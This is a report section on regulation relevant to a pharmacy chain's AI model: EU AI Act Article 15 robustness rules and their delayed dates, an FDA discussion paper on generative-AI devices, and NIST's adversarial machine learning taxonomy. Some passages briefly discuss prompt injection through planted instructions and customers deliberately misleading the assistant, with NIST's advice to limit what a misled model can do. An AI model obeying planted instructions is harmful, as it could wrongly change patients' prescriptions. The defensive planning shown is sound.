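Official texts support much of this plan, but none of those below sets a maximum failure rate or an attack budget. The main EU requirements are in Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it.

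Article 15 also treats mistakes and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those arising from interaction with people, which seems to cover a customer who misremembers a dose. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which seems to cover planted instructions. A customer who deliberately misleads the assistant is harder to classify, because the chain has authorised that customer to use it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

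The requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The later date would probably apply to the pharmacy assistant if it counted as a medical device.

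Most of the technical standards that would help companies show compliance are also missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. A company preparing now therefore has to choose and justify its own tests.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), it outlines a way to judge risk on two scales: how strongly a device directs its user towards an action, or acts by itself, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. By this reasoning, an assistant that tells a customer to change a dose needs stronger evidence than one that explains a leaflet. The FDA also discusses assessing a device's competence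 before it goes on sale, in a way loosely inspired by how doctors are trained and evaluated.

None of this is binding. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it has drawn more than 500 comments. The FDA also issued draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices over their lifecycle, including monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency still planned to finalise it. An FDA official quoted there said that developers should validate AI on the population that will use it. For the pharmacy chain, that population includes customers as well as pharmacists.

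The FDA lets manufacturers agree in advance on a plan for future changes to a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the plan includes performance requirements for the changes, and a manufacturer who follows it needn't file a new supplement for each change if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final but nonbinding recommendations for these plans in August 2025. The plans fit well with fixed pass marks and a new test at every release.

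NIST's March 2025 taxonomy is a reference work and deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use a system. NIST does recommend measuring robustness, accuracy and other qualities together, since improving one can harm another, and continuing to evaluate models after release. It also warns that tests may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve. It therefore suggests that designers assume some prompt injections will succeed and limit what a misled model can do. For the pharmacy chain, that could mean letting the assistant explain prescriptions but never change them.
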